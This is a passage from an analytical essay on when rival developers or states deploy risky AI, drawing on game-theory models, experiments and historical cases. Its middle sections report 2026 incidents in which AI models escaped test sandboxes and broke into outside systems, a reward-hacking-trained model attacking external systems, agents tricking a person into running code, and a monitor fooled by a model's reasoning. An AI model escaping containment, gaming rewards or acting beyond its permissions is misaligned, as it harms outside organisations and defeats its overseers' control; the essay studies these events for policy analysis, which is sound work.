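There can be too little entry even when firms aren't waiting to learn from each other. Suppose the first deployer has almost no lasting advantage and the designs are independent, so a firm learns nothing about its own system from its rival's failure. The firm may still wait, because the rival's system will probably fail and leave the firm the whole market. Similarly, in the running example, the second deployer gains partly because the first is weakened.

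Choi and colleagues extend their model so that competition reduces total profits as well as dividing them. In the part of the race regime they examine, a small reduction widens the range in which both firms deploy early even though waiting would be better for them jointly, because it makes joint early deployment even worse compared with waiting.

### Losses that the firms don't count

All of these conclusions compare competition with what would be best for the two firms, which count only their own liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on outsiders, appear late or are hard to trace. In those cases, liability is likely to be well below the total damage.

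This can reverse the judgement that firms deploy too little. In the last case of the first table, with a 30% risk and a 75% test, early deployment is worthwhile if the loss from a failure is less than 4.15 times the benefit of a safe system. For the firms, the ratio is 4. If it were 5 for society as a whole, the firms' reluctance to go first would prevent an early deployment that isn't worthwhile for society. Choi and colleagues show more generally that society is better off if neither firm deploys early, provided the damage is large enough and the second period doesn't count for too much more than the first. Correctly set liability could align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm might still gain by rushing.

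For a state, *L* should include everything the government counts as a loss, from economic damage to lost control over its military systems. A government that ignores harm abroad has the same problem as a firm that ignores harm to outsiders.

The model also assumes that the sides are equal and that there are only two dates. It can't represent a frontrunner with a six-month lead, or gradually improving technology that could push a race to ever earlier dates. Waiting always takes one full period. The model can show whether learning and preemption favour a rush, but not how many months early the rush will come.

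### If a failure cannot be undone

The assumption with the largest effect is that an unsafe system does damage for one period and then stops. This makes early deployment an experiment with a small downside, especially if the second period is long, because a safe system brings benefits in both periods while a failure does harm only in the first. Suppose the second period weighs five times as much as the first, with identical designs, a 90% test, *k* = 0.75 and *L* = 4. At a 45% risk of failure, both firms then deploy early, for a payoff of 0.75 each. They would make the same choice if they decided jointly, since waiting together would give only 0.52.

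If they could not withdraw the failed system and lost *L* in every period, the same early deployment would be worth −3.75 to each of them. A sensible experiment would become a large loss, even though the chance of failure and the damage per period stayed the same.

Choi and colleagues mention irreversible deployment only in a footnote, where they say that it reduces the value of the information a lone firm gets from deploying to zero. The firm still finds out that its system is unsafe, but it can't act on the discovery. Only a rival that deploys second can use what the first firm learned by taking the risk.

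This doesn't necessarily prevent a race. If the periods are again equal but an unsafe system does lasting damage whenever it is deployed, *L* doubles from 4 to 8. With identical designs and a 90% test, joint waiting is better above a 13.4% risk, but both firms are certain to deploy early up to 14.7% and might do so up to 15.8%. The race occurs at roughly half the risk it did before, but each failure is twice as bad. If the lasting harm also fell on the side that waited, waiting would protect it even less, as in Tan's model.

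Irreversibility also makes the scale of deployment matter, but the firms in Choi and colleagues' model can deploy only fully or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy where each sector can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors already using the technology can't switch back. The best policy is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add others as time passes without a disaster.

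They also find that when potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should, after an initial period, spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and most of the benefits are far enough in the future that a short delay loses little of their value. But this advice is for a single planner. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a state that would lose its lead by waiting can't assume that a short delay would do it little harm.

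Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if only real use reveals the harm, and the chance of noticing it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose full adoption is worth 1 per period if the technology is safe and −4 if it is harmful, there are two equally weighted periods, and the risk is 20%. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt everywhere at once, for an expected payoff of 0.8. If it is irreversible, adopting everywhere at once is worth nothing on average, and so is waiting a period and then adopting everywhere. Adopting in half the economy, and extending it to the rest only if no harm appears, is worth 0.2. (The 2024 draft misprints some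 of the formulas for these cases, so the figures here come directly from its payoffs.)

A limited deployment could also change the timing game. The first deployer gets some information while taking only part of the risk, but it probably gets only part of the advantage, and the rival may learn from the deployment too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that can release its system to a small group of users before deciding on a wider release. A limited release is most useful when the risk is very uncertain and the developer can still withdraw the system. The paper gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about the risks before deploying it more widely.

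Restricting the number of users limits the damage only if most of the danger comes from those users or from the system's effect on them. A highly capable misaligned system might use even a small trial to copy itself elsewhere. If this is a risk, an analyst should treat the trial as an irreversible deployment.

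## Judging how much a rival's failure would teach

In the running example, the second deployer gets a payoff of 60 if the first deployment fails, and part of that payoff comes from what it learns from the failure. To learn anything useful, it has to survive the failure, see it, recognise it as an alignment failure, have a system similar enough for the lesson to apply, and have time to act on it.

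An analyst can estimate the probability of each of the five conditions, assuming the ones before it hold, and multiply the estimates. If each probability is 80%, the second side learns the lesson only 33% of the time. Suppose 40 of the 60 comes from learning. If the second side always learned the lesson, racing sides would deploy at a 30% risk of failure, as before. If it learned the lesson 33% of the time, they would deploy at a 34% risk, and if it never learned anything, at 37%.

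Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but several incidents in 2026 give some evidence about each.

### Who found the 2026 incidents, and when

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems (Fortune, 2026). The company did not yet know whose model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, including one it had not released. During a test of hacking ability, the models had left a closed environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers.

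OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI had failed to notice an operation lasting days. Both accounts could be true if the team discovered the activity late.

Anthropic began checking its own test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, which its first search had missed.

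| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July 2026 | Hugging Face, which stopped it; OpenAI then identified its own models | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | after 31 August |

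These incidents all happened in testing, so none is a failed deployment in the sense used so far. But a side watching a rival's deployment would have the same trouble noticing and interpreting what went wrong.

### Surviving the failure and seeing it

An analyst can estimate the second side's chance of surviving a failure by listing the kinds of failure and asking which would leave that side able to act. Counting failures without weighing them by harm can mislead. In the earlier example of local and global failures, nine failures in ten are survivable, but the global ones account for about 85% of the deployer's expected harm. A rival will probably be able to study only the milder failures, so it has to guess what the worst kind would look like.

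Past incidents give a rough idea of how long a failure stays hidden. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three to seven months, although the company had complete records. The two affected organisations it could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either. These delays probably understate how long failures stay hidden, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. However, Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

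The news spread abroad quickly once the companies published it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026), a detailed account on a Chinese news site, appeared on 1 August, two days after Anthropic's announcement. The long delay came before publication, inside the company, and a state that kept its deployment secret could make that delay much longer.

However, publishing an account of a failure doesn't guarantee that people will notice it. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, points out that in April, deep in a 244-page document, Anthropic had described an earlier model's escape from a test environment, and that few people reacted.

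### Telling an alignment failure from misuse or error

When an AI system does damage, an attacker may have directed it, an engineer may have configured something wrongly, or the system may have pursued aims that nobody intended. These causes can combine. Digital Spirits describes a case of misuse that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state hacking group used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several operations. In an attack on a Mexican water utility, by contrast, the attackers had not planned to reach the physical equipment, and Claude singled it out as a target without prompting.

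Even the developer can misdiagnose a failure. On 30 July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless.

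Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record and changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed this incident, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

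A rival would have had neither the model nor the full records. An analyst estimating the rival's chance of a correct diagnosis should therefore ask what evidence would reach it, and how soon. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted far more detail than OpenAI's first disclosure gave. OpenAI later published a technical report, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that METR's independent review was also out by early September.

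Regulators had trouble too. The European Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A foreign rival with no legal right to request this information would presumably learn less.

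### Whether the lesson carries over

The best way to estimate the correlation between the two sides' designs is to run the same tests on both systems. If systems fail 20% of the tests overall, but 60% of the tests that the rival's system fails, the correlation is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%.

Published evidence is much cruder than this, but it shows that similar faults occur in different developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic take unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). There were 19 such actions in total (Jungco, 2026, *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*). On 6 August, Meta disclosed a further hacking incident involving one of its models,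 as Digital Spirits notes. But the correlation can't be calculated from a count of incidents, because it depends on how often one system fails when the other doesn't.

Faults also vary widely between models from the same company. In Anthropic's simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A rival that drew conclusions about Claude models in general from one model's failure could be badly wrong about the next model.

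An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests one reason why faults recur. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks on which it could get high scores by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, much as other companies' models had done that summer. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. If this explanation is right, two systems built separately could share a fault because both developers' training rewards cheating. A developer that had fixed its training tasks would then have less to learn from a rival's failure. An analyst should therefore compare how the two sides train their systems as well as how they design them.

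Some comparisons between American and Chinese systems are already possible because some Chinese models are open. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face used one of them, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to investigate the break-in. Anyone can run safety tests on an open model, but outsiders can't test a secret military system.

Firms in other industries do act on what they learn from a rival's failure. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites work by Krieger showing that when a drug company abandons a project, rivals using similar technology become more likely to drop theirs, even though they have one less competitor. But drug regulators require companies to report trial results at every phase, so rivals know fairly accurately what happened.

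### Having time to act, and using it

The second side needs time to diagnose the fault, check its own system and fix it before it has to deploy. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review and had resumed them with new safeguards by 31 August, less than six weeks later. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026).

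Fixing the models themselves was slower. In a later study, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. If the first deployer repairs its system and tries again within a month or two, the second may be able to copy better containment but not a fix for the underlying fault. The first deployer also learns from its failure and has better records of it, so only part of the lesson gives its rival an advantage.

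There is good evidence that one company changed its practices because of another's failure. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review and showed that it needed to strengthen the test environments themselves. Its simulations also drew on details that OpenAI had published. But not every change that followed was a response. ITPro lists the reassignment of 150 engineers to security among the new measures, but Anthropic describes a reassignment of that size that began in the spring.

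Others drew different lessons from the same event. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The newsletter Platformer reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. The Chinese article also emphasises the refusal and the Chinese model that helped instead. A government could take that as a reason to promote its own models without checking whether they have the fault that caused the incident.

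### When nothing seems to go wrong

If a rival deploys and no failure appears, its system may be safe, a failure may be hidden, or the harm may not have happened yet. An observer can calculate the remaining risk the same way as after a clean test result, replacing the test's accuracy with the chance that a failure would have become visible by now.

Suppose the prior risk of failure is 20%, and 60% of failures eventually become public, after a year on average. After six months with no public failure, the risk has fallen only to 16%. After two years it is 11%, and it can never fall below 9%. If every failure eventually became public, two years without one would reduce the risk to about 3%.

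These figures assume a failure is equally likely to come to light in any month. They are too optimistic for a system that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious harm, because the second side learns almost nothing from the quiet months before then. The second side is also observing the rival's system, so what it learns applies to its own only to the extent that the two designs are correlated.

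Silence before anyone deploys is also hard to interpret, because a rival that hasn't deployed may just be cautious or may have found a flaw and kept quiet. Suppose A's own tests have left it 70% confident that a design it shares with B is safe. If the design has a flaw, B's tests had a 60% chance of finding it. B would have deployed by now with 50% probability if its tests had found nothing. Since B hasn't deployed, A's confidence should fall to 59%.

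### Private bad news and compulsory disclosure

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, several firms consider a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, and only the first to invest can profit. While it waits, each firm runs its own tests, which may expose a bad project at any time but never fail a good one. A failed test becomes public with a fixed probability and otherwise stays secret. Being first to invest therefore carries a *winner's curse*: it is partly bad news, because rivals may have held back after a secret failure.

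In a winner-takes-all race between equal firms, compulsory disclosure leads the firms to use the extra information to invest sooner, but it doesn't prevent bad investments. Suppose two firms think a project has a 50% chance of being good, investing costs 0.7, a good project earns 1, and each firm's tests expose a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. With full disclosure, both firms try to invest after about six months. With complete secrecy, neither invests before about 13 months. In both cases, the firms invest when they are 70% confident that the project is good, so 30% of investments are in bad projects and the firms' expected profit is zero.

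Disclosure can do harm if society loses more from a failure than the firms do. In this example, if society loses more than 2.3 times as much from a bad investment as it gains from a good one, secrecy is better because it delays an investment whose expected value to society is negative. But secrecy doesn't make the failures less likely.

The results change when one firm discloses more than the other. The more secretive firm has an advantage because it sees more of its rival's failures than the rival sees of the secretive firm's. This makes the competition less even, and joint profits are highest when one firm discloses everything and the other nothing. A rule that makes both firms more open can raise or lower joint profits, depending on how much the runner-up earns from a good project. Suppose the chance that the project is good is 60%, the cost is still 0.7, and one firm discloses 20 percentage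 points more of its failures than the other. If the runner-up gets less than 22% of the winner's profit from a good project, any increase in openness by both firms lowers joint profits. If it gets more than 53%, joint profits are highest under the most open rule.

Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a regulator should make the race less winner-takes-all before promoting transparency. They also find that a moderate reward for disclosure works better than a large one, which would lead both firms to disclose.

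This argument against reporting AI failures depends on the model's assumptions. The race in the model ends with the first investment, so the results cover only bad news found beforehand, not failures reported after deployment. In the model, a disclosed failure also proves that the project is bad and makes everyone give up, whereas the 2026 disclosures were open to dispute and led to pauses of a few weeks. The model's firms can also prove what they found. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that without proof, a firm would always claim to have found a failure in order to discourage its rivals. A state that warned its rival about a dangerous design would face the same suspicion unless it provided evidence that the rival could check.

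### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

Tan argues that a warning shot, a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger, would not slow a winner-takes-all race. Both sides would expect a catastrophe to do more harm, but shared harm doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second, except that it gives a state that thinks its own system is safer more reason to hurry. Tan makes an exception for a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the deployer liable or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

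Others expect warning shots to work by changing what governments believe about the risk, and Tan's payoffs partly support this view. With a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a harm of 500, a prize of 150 is large enough that a state would deploy even if its rival never did. If a disaster doubles the estimated harm to 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 262.5 for that to be true. Each state would then wait if it expected the other to wait, so a rush to deploy is no longer the only equilibrium, though it is still possible. For this to happen, both governments have to raise their estimates of the harm, and each has to know that the other has done so.

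A warning shot may also make the prize look bigger. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI presented the Hugging Face incident in the way that suited it best, since a warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. If the disaster that doubled the estimated harm also convinced both governments that the prize was worth 300, each would again deploy regardless of what the other did.

The political reaction to AI incidents in 2026 had little to do with how much damage each one did. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Digital Spirits calls this the biggest warning before the summer, but it got little attention. The OpenAI incident did far less harm, yet on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and fifteen Republican state attorneys general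 wrote to the company about it. Digital Spirits suggests that the later incidents may have had more effect partly because the companies stressed their importance.

Some politicians wanted disclosure requirements, not just letters. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* quotes a congressman calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and describes a draft bill that would require leading developers to disclose risks. But Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington in the week after the company's announcement, pressing for the quick release of its latest model.

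Both companies paused briefly, and neither left the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes the argument that a cautious laboratory that stopped alone would lose its influence without slowing the others, and should instead call publicly for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic said on 31 August that it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

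This fits Tan's prediction that alarm alone won't end a race, but it also shows that a small failure can make companies delay some of their work. It is weaker evidence about states, because both companies paused after finding faults in their own models, while a waiting state would have to delay its system because of a failure abroad.

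## Checking the models against experiments and past technologies

Laboratory experiments test timing models most directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate what the theory predicts. Real technologies involved larger stakes, but nobody knows the L and F curves that the firms faced.

### Races in the laboratory

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) had 72 students compete for investments. Each investment's value moved at random with an upward trend, and the investment could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost of between 50 and 80 points and could invest once the value was above it. In groups of three, the first to invest received the value minus their cost, and the other two got nothing. The students also played without rivals.

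Without rivals, students typically invested when the value reached about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another, which had a different growth rate and a lower risk that the investment would vanish. With two rivals, they invested at about 66 or 67 in both versions. The theory predicts that the growth rate and the risk of vanishing matter to a lone investor but hardly at all in a race. Similarly, in the running example, the discount rate and the speed of learning don't affect the risk that racing sides accept.

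The theory was less accurate about students without rivals. For someone with an average cost of 65, the best point to invest was about 98 in the first version and 117 in the second, but students typically invested when the value was 20 or 30 points lower. Students in groups of three invested close to the predicted values. Competition therefore made less difference than the theory implies, because people were impatient even without it. The running example, in which a lone developer accepts an 8% risk, may also assume too much patience.

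Students in the races invested earlier as they gained experience. In the first rounds, they invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above their cost. This margin then shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round over 25 rounds, even though a margin of 7.5 would have earned them the most against the other students' actual choices.

The software didn't let anyone invest at a loss, so the experiment can't show whether people would rush into a bet that loses on average, as Tan's states do. The students also couldn't learn anything about their own prospects from a rival's investment.

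In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players chose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one, which moved them 1.5 times as far and earned them a larger immediate payment. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but could then lose all their earnings. The probability of that loss depended on the share of unsafe steps they had taken, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

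The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. In the timing models, a side deploys later when its private harm is greater, so these results are a reason to doubt that real decision-makers respond to risk as precisely as the models' curves imply.

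The best predictor of an unsafe step was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe step were almost twice as high if the rival had just taken one. The evidence that falling behind matters was weaker, and the statistical significance of that effect depended on what else the researchers included in the analysis. Both findings come from exploratory work done after the researchers' original predictions failed.

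### Waiting contests in the laboratory

*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) tested how people behave in such contests. The 190 participants played 20 rounds in changing pairs. Both players began each round in a market that paid them 100 points a second while they shared it and paid 400 to a player who had it alone. Each player also had a private cost per second, usually between those two figures, so most players lost points until their rival left. Each second, there was a 1% chance that the round would end.

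In the last ten rounds, the higher-cost player left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost player in 18%. In the other 6%, the game ended by chance before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.

This supports the common-sense view that the side hurt more by waiting gives in first. The random equilibrium for players who know each other's payoffs implies the opposite. The experiment had a different equilibrium because costs were private and a rival's cost might be so low that it would never want to leave. The chance of facing such a rival was about 2% in half the sessions and 14% in the rest, and contests ended sooner where it was higher, as the theory predicts. By the same logic, a state that suspects its rival will never deploy first should stop waiting sooner.

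Predictions can be less accurate when all the players know each other's payoffs. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three people with this knowledge waited for one of them to volunteer. The person who should have volunteered according to the theory did so only 41% of the time. The earlier conclusion that a six-month lead determines which state goes first relies on similar reasoning, so it is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem.

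The exit experiment, like the investment game, left out the information spillover. A player who outlasted a rival gained a market but learned nothing about whether being in it was safe.

### What happened to pioneers

Until the early 1990s, most studies of consumer and industrial markets found that the first firm to enter kept a large advantage. In the main database, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%. But the database included only surviving businesses and used their own reports of whether they had been pioneers, and more than half said they had.

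Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked instead for accounts written as each market developed. They used hundreds of articles and books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and had enough information to measure the pioneer's performance in 36. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling the product under its original brand name.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
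|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

An early leader is the firm with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, though the average was five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In an article for MarketingProfs, a marketing website, Tellis and Golder report that most pioneers also failed in a larger set of 66 markets.

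Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders because they had succeeded, so the table compares every pioneer with the best of its followers and doesn't show that F was above L. With about ten brands per category, the average brand had at most about 10% of the market, which was also the pioneers' share. A firm deciding whether to wait can't assume it will be the follower that wins.

Min's dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, compares pioneers with ordinary early followers in industrial markets and reaches a different result. Where the new product was an incremental improvement, the 184 pioneers survived significantly better than the 298 followers. In markets for really new products, the 55 pioneers did not survive better than the 101 followers. Advanced AI is presumably closer to the really new products.

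The results also depend on how researchers define a market. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copiers, when it was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the share of pioneers that still led from 11% to 14%. Golder and Tellis avoided narrow categories because any market leader can be called the pioneer of a small enough one. Claims about who is "first" in AI also depend on how narrowly the category is defined.

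*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) measured profit instead of market share. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. Going first could still have been the right choice, because at a discount rate of 10%, the first 12 to 14 years account for 70–75% of the present value of a constant annual profit. But the study used the same database that Golder and Tellis had criticised, so failed pioneers may be missing from its results as well.

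Firms also choose when to enter, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. A very capable firm may enter early and succeed because of its skills rather than its timing. A laboratory with the best engineers would probably do well whether it deployed first or second, so we could learn little about either curve from its success.

The later research is more useful for explaining why pioneers keep or lose their lead. Lieberman and Montgomery argue that a lasting advantage needs a specific source, such as technology rivals can't copy, scarce resources the pioneer can take first, customers who find it hard to switch, or a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it. They also cite Mansfield, who found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost and copied 60% of them within four years.

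*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers failed more often and had lower market shares where later versions of the technology were much better than early ones. AI systems improve quickly, which might favour the second deployer, but only if the first can't upgrade its own system just as fast.

### Evidence from firms adopting technology

Studies of firms that buy new equipment are closer to the original timing models, but Hoppe found that few of them test the strategic part of the theory. The clearest evidence of preemption comes from Genesove's study of how American daily newspapers adopted offset printing presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than newspapers elsewhere were. Karshenas and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and found little sign that the order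 of adoption mattered, while firm size and expectations about the technology mattered more.

Long delays can also have causes other than a war of attrition. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, was available from 1949, but Hoppe reports that the first major American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. By 1980, the furnaces made up 80% of American capacity, so they were clearly worth adopting. One proposed explanation is that firms were waiting for the technology to improve, as they might have done even without rivals. A state that holds back an AI system may likewise be waiting for its own engineers to improve it.

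### The Comet and its American successors

The British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in January and April 1954, killing 56 people, and the British government grounded the aircraft. Boeing's 707 later sold far better, but the dates don't support the explanation that Boeing, as the second mover, succeeded because it waited and learned.

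| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 1952 | Boeing commits money to a jet prototype |
| May 1952 | The Comet enters airline service |
| January and April 1954 | Two Comets break up in flight |
| July 1954 | Boeing's prototype flies |
| Early 1955 | A public inquiry reports that metal fatigue was the cause |
| June 1955 | Douglas commits to building the DC-8 |
| September 1956 | The Soviet Tu-104 enters airline service |
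| October 1958 | A redesigned Comet and the Boeing 707 begin transatlantic service |
| September 1959 | The DC-8 enters airline service |

Boeing started its prototype at about the time of the Comet's first commercial flight and flew it before the inquiry reported. It had no jet airliner to put into service in 1952 or 1954, so it had no L to compare with F at those dates. It was building an aircraft on its own schedule rather than competing to go second, and it had already learned a lot about large jets from its earlier jet bombers.

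Boeing still had the inquiry's findings more than three years before the 707 entered service, which gave it time to check its design against them. We can't tell from the dates how much Boeing changed the design as a result. The failure also helped Boeing by keeping the Comet out of airline service for four and a half years, a benefit unrelated to learning. In the running example, the second deployer's payoff of 60 after a failure combines these two benefits, and the Comet's history doesn't separate them either.

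Douglas is a better candidate for deliberate waiting, since it committed to the DC-8 only after the inquiry had reported. But it was also selling propeller airliners that a jet would replace. In Dutta and colleagues' model, having existing products to replace is enough to make an established firm's best date for going first later. We would need evidence from Douglas's own decisions at the time to show that it waited in order to learn. If it did, the delay was expensive, because it sold fewer DC-8s than Boeing sold 707s.

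The Comet also shows how a first deployer can misjudge L. In de Havilland's fatigue test, a section of fuselage lasted more than 15,000 simulated flights, but the two aircraft broke up after roughly 1,300 and 900. Before that test, engineers had put the section under much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points and made the result misleading. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the test accuracy *b* was far lower than de Havilland believed, so a clean result should have reduced its estimate of the risk much less than it did.

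### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept operating and expanded.

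Nothing in the order in which Waymo and Cruise deployed driverless cars suggests that Waymo held back to see what would happen to Cruise. Waymo was first near Phoenix, where it opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, and a close second in San Francisco. Cruise became the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, when Waymo was already running driverless cars there too. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

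The accident did offer a technical lesson. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it moved to the roadside when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo could learn this from published accounts, but its later expansion doesn't show that it needed to, because it may already have solved the problem or its design may never have had it. To find out, an outsider would need to know how Waymo's cars behaved in the same situation before and after October 2023.

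Cruise's handling of the accident also contributed to its suspension, because California accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. The closure has more than one explanation, as General Motors cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition.

Most of the loss fell on Cruise because the regulator suspended its permits and left Waymo's in place. Waymo's F after the failure therefore included the benefit of a weakened competitor. If California had suspended every driverless service, Waymo would have shared the loss. So who bears the harm from a failure depends partly on whether governments act against one developer or the whole industry.

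### How these cases differ from advanced AI

The Comet crashes and the Cruise accident harmed the companies responsible and people in or near the vehicles. Their rivals, Boeing and Waymo, could carry on, and neither would have suffered less by going first. These cases are therefore a better guide to limited AI failures than to a catastrophe that crosses borders.

Investigators could also examine the machine that failed. In the Comet case, they recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean and repeatedly pressurised a complete fuselage in a water tank until it burst. Their public report gave foreign manufacturers the same findings as British ones. If a state's secret AI system failed, its rival would have neither the system nor a public report. The dispute over Cruise's video suggests that even a regulated company may not promptly give a full account of a failure.

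Boeing had time to learn from the inquiry into the Comet crashes. Its 707 entered service six and a half years after the Comet, and the inquiry reported about ten months after the second crash. With AI developers only months apart, the second developer might have to make its deployment decision before it received an equally thorough report.

Airlines could buy a different aircraft and passengers could use a different taxi, which limited what a pioneer gained from being first and left room for a follower that invested heavily. Golder and Tellis suggest that the early leaders succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to developing the market. A state that used AI to gain a military lead wouldn't depend on customer loyalty, and its rival couldn't recover just by offering a better product. The commercial record therefore probably understates the advantage of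 going first for such a state, if the system works.

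## Testing whether mutual waiting would hold

In RAND's model of two countries racing to build AGI, a large shared harm can make restraint stable, but only while each country expects the other to hold back. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when that expectation can last. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a developer that stops can never restart, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that developers can pause and resume whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh are still revising both papers. The results below come from the August version of the first and the September version of the second, but MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists versions dated November and October 2026.

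In these models, the danger comes from developing more capable technology, whereas in most of the earlier ones an unsafe system does harm only after someone deploys it. Two states that agreed to postpone deployment but kept training better systems would therefore run the same risk as before. A disaster permanently ends both sides' income, so they share the harm fully. The papers describe firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

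### A rule for when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm's income rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, both face a hazard of disaster, which never falls as the technology improves. Once both have stopped, the hazard ends and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

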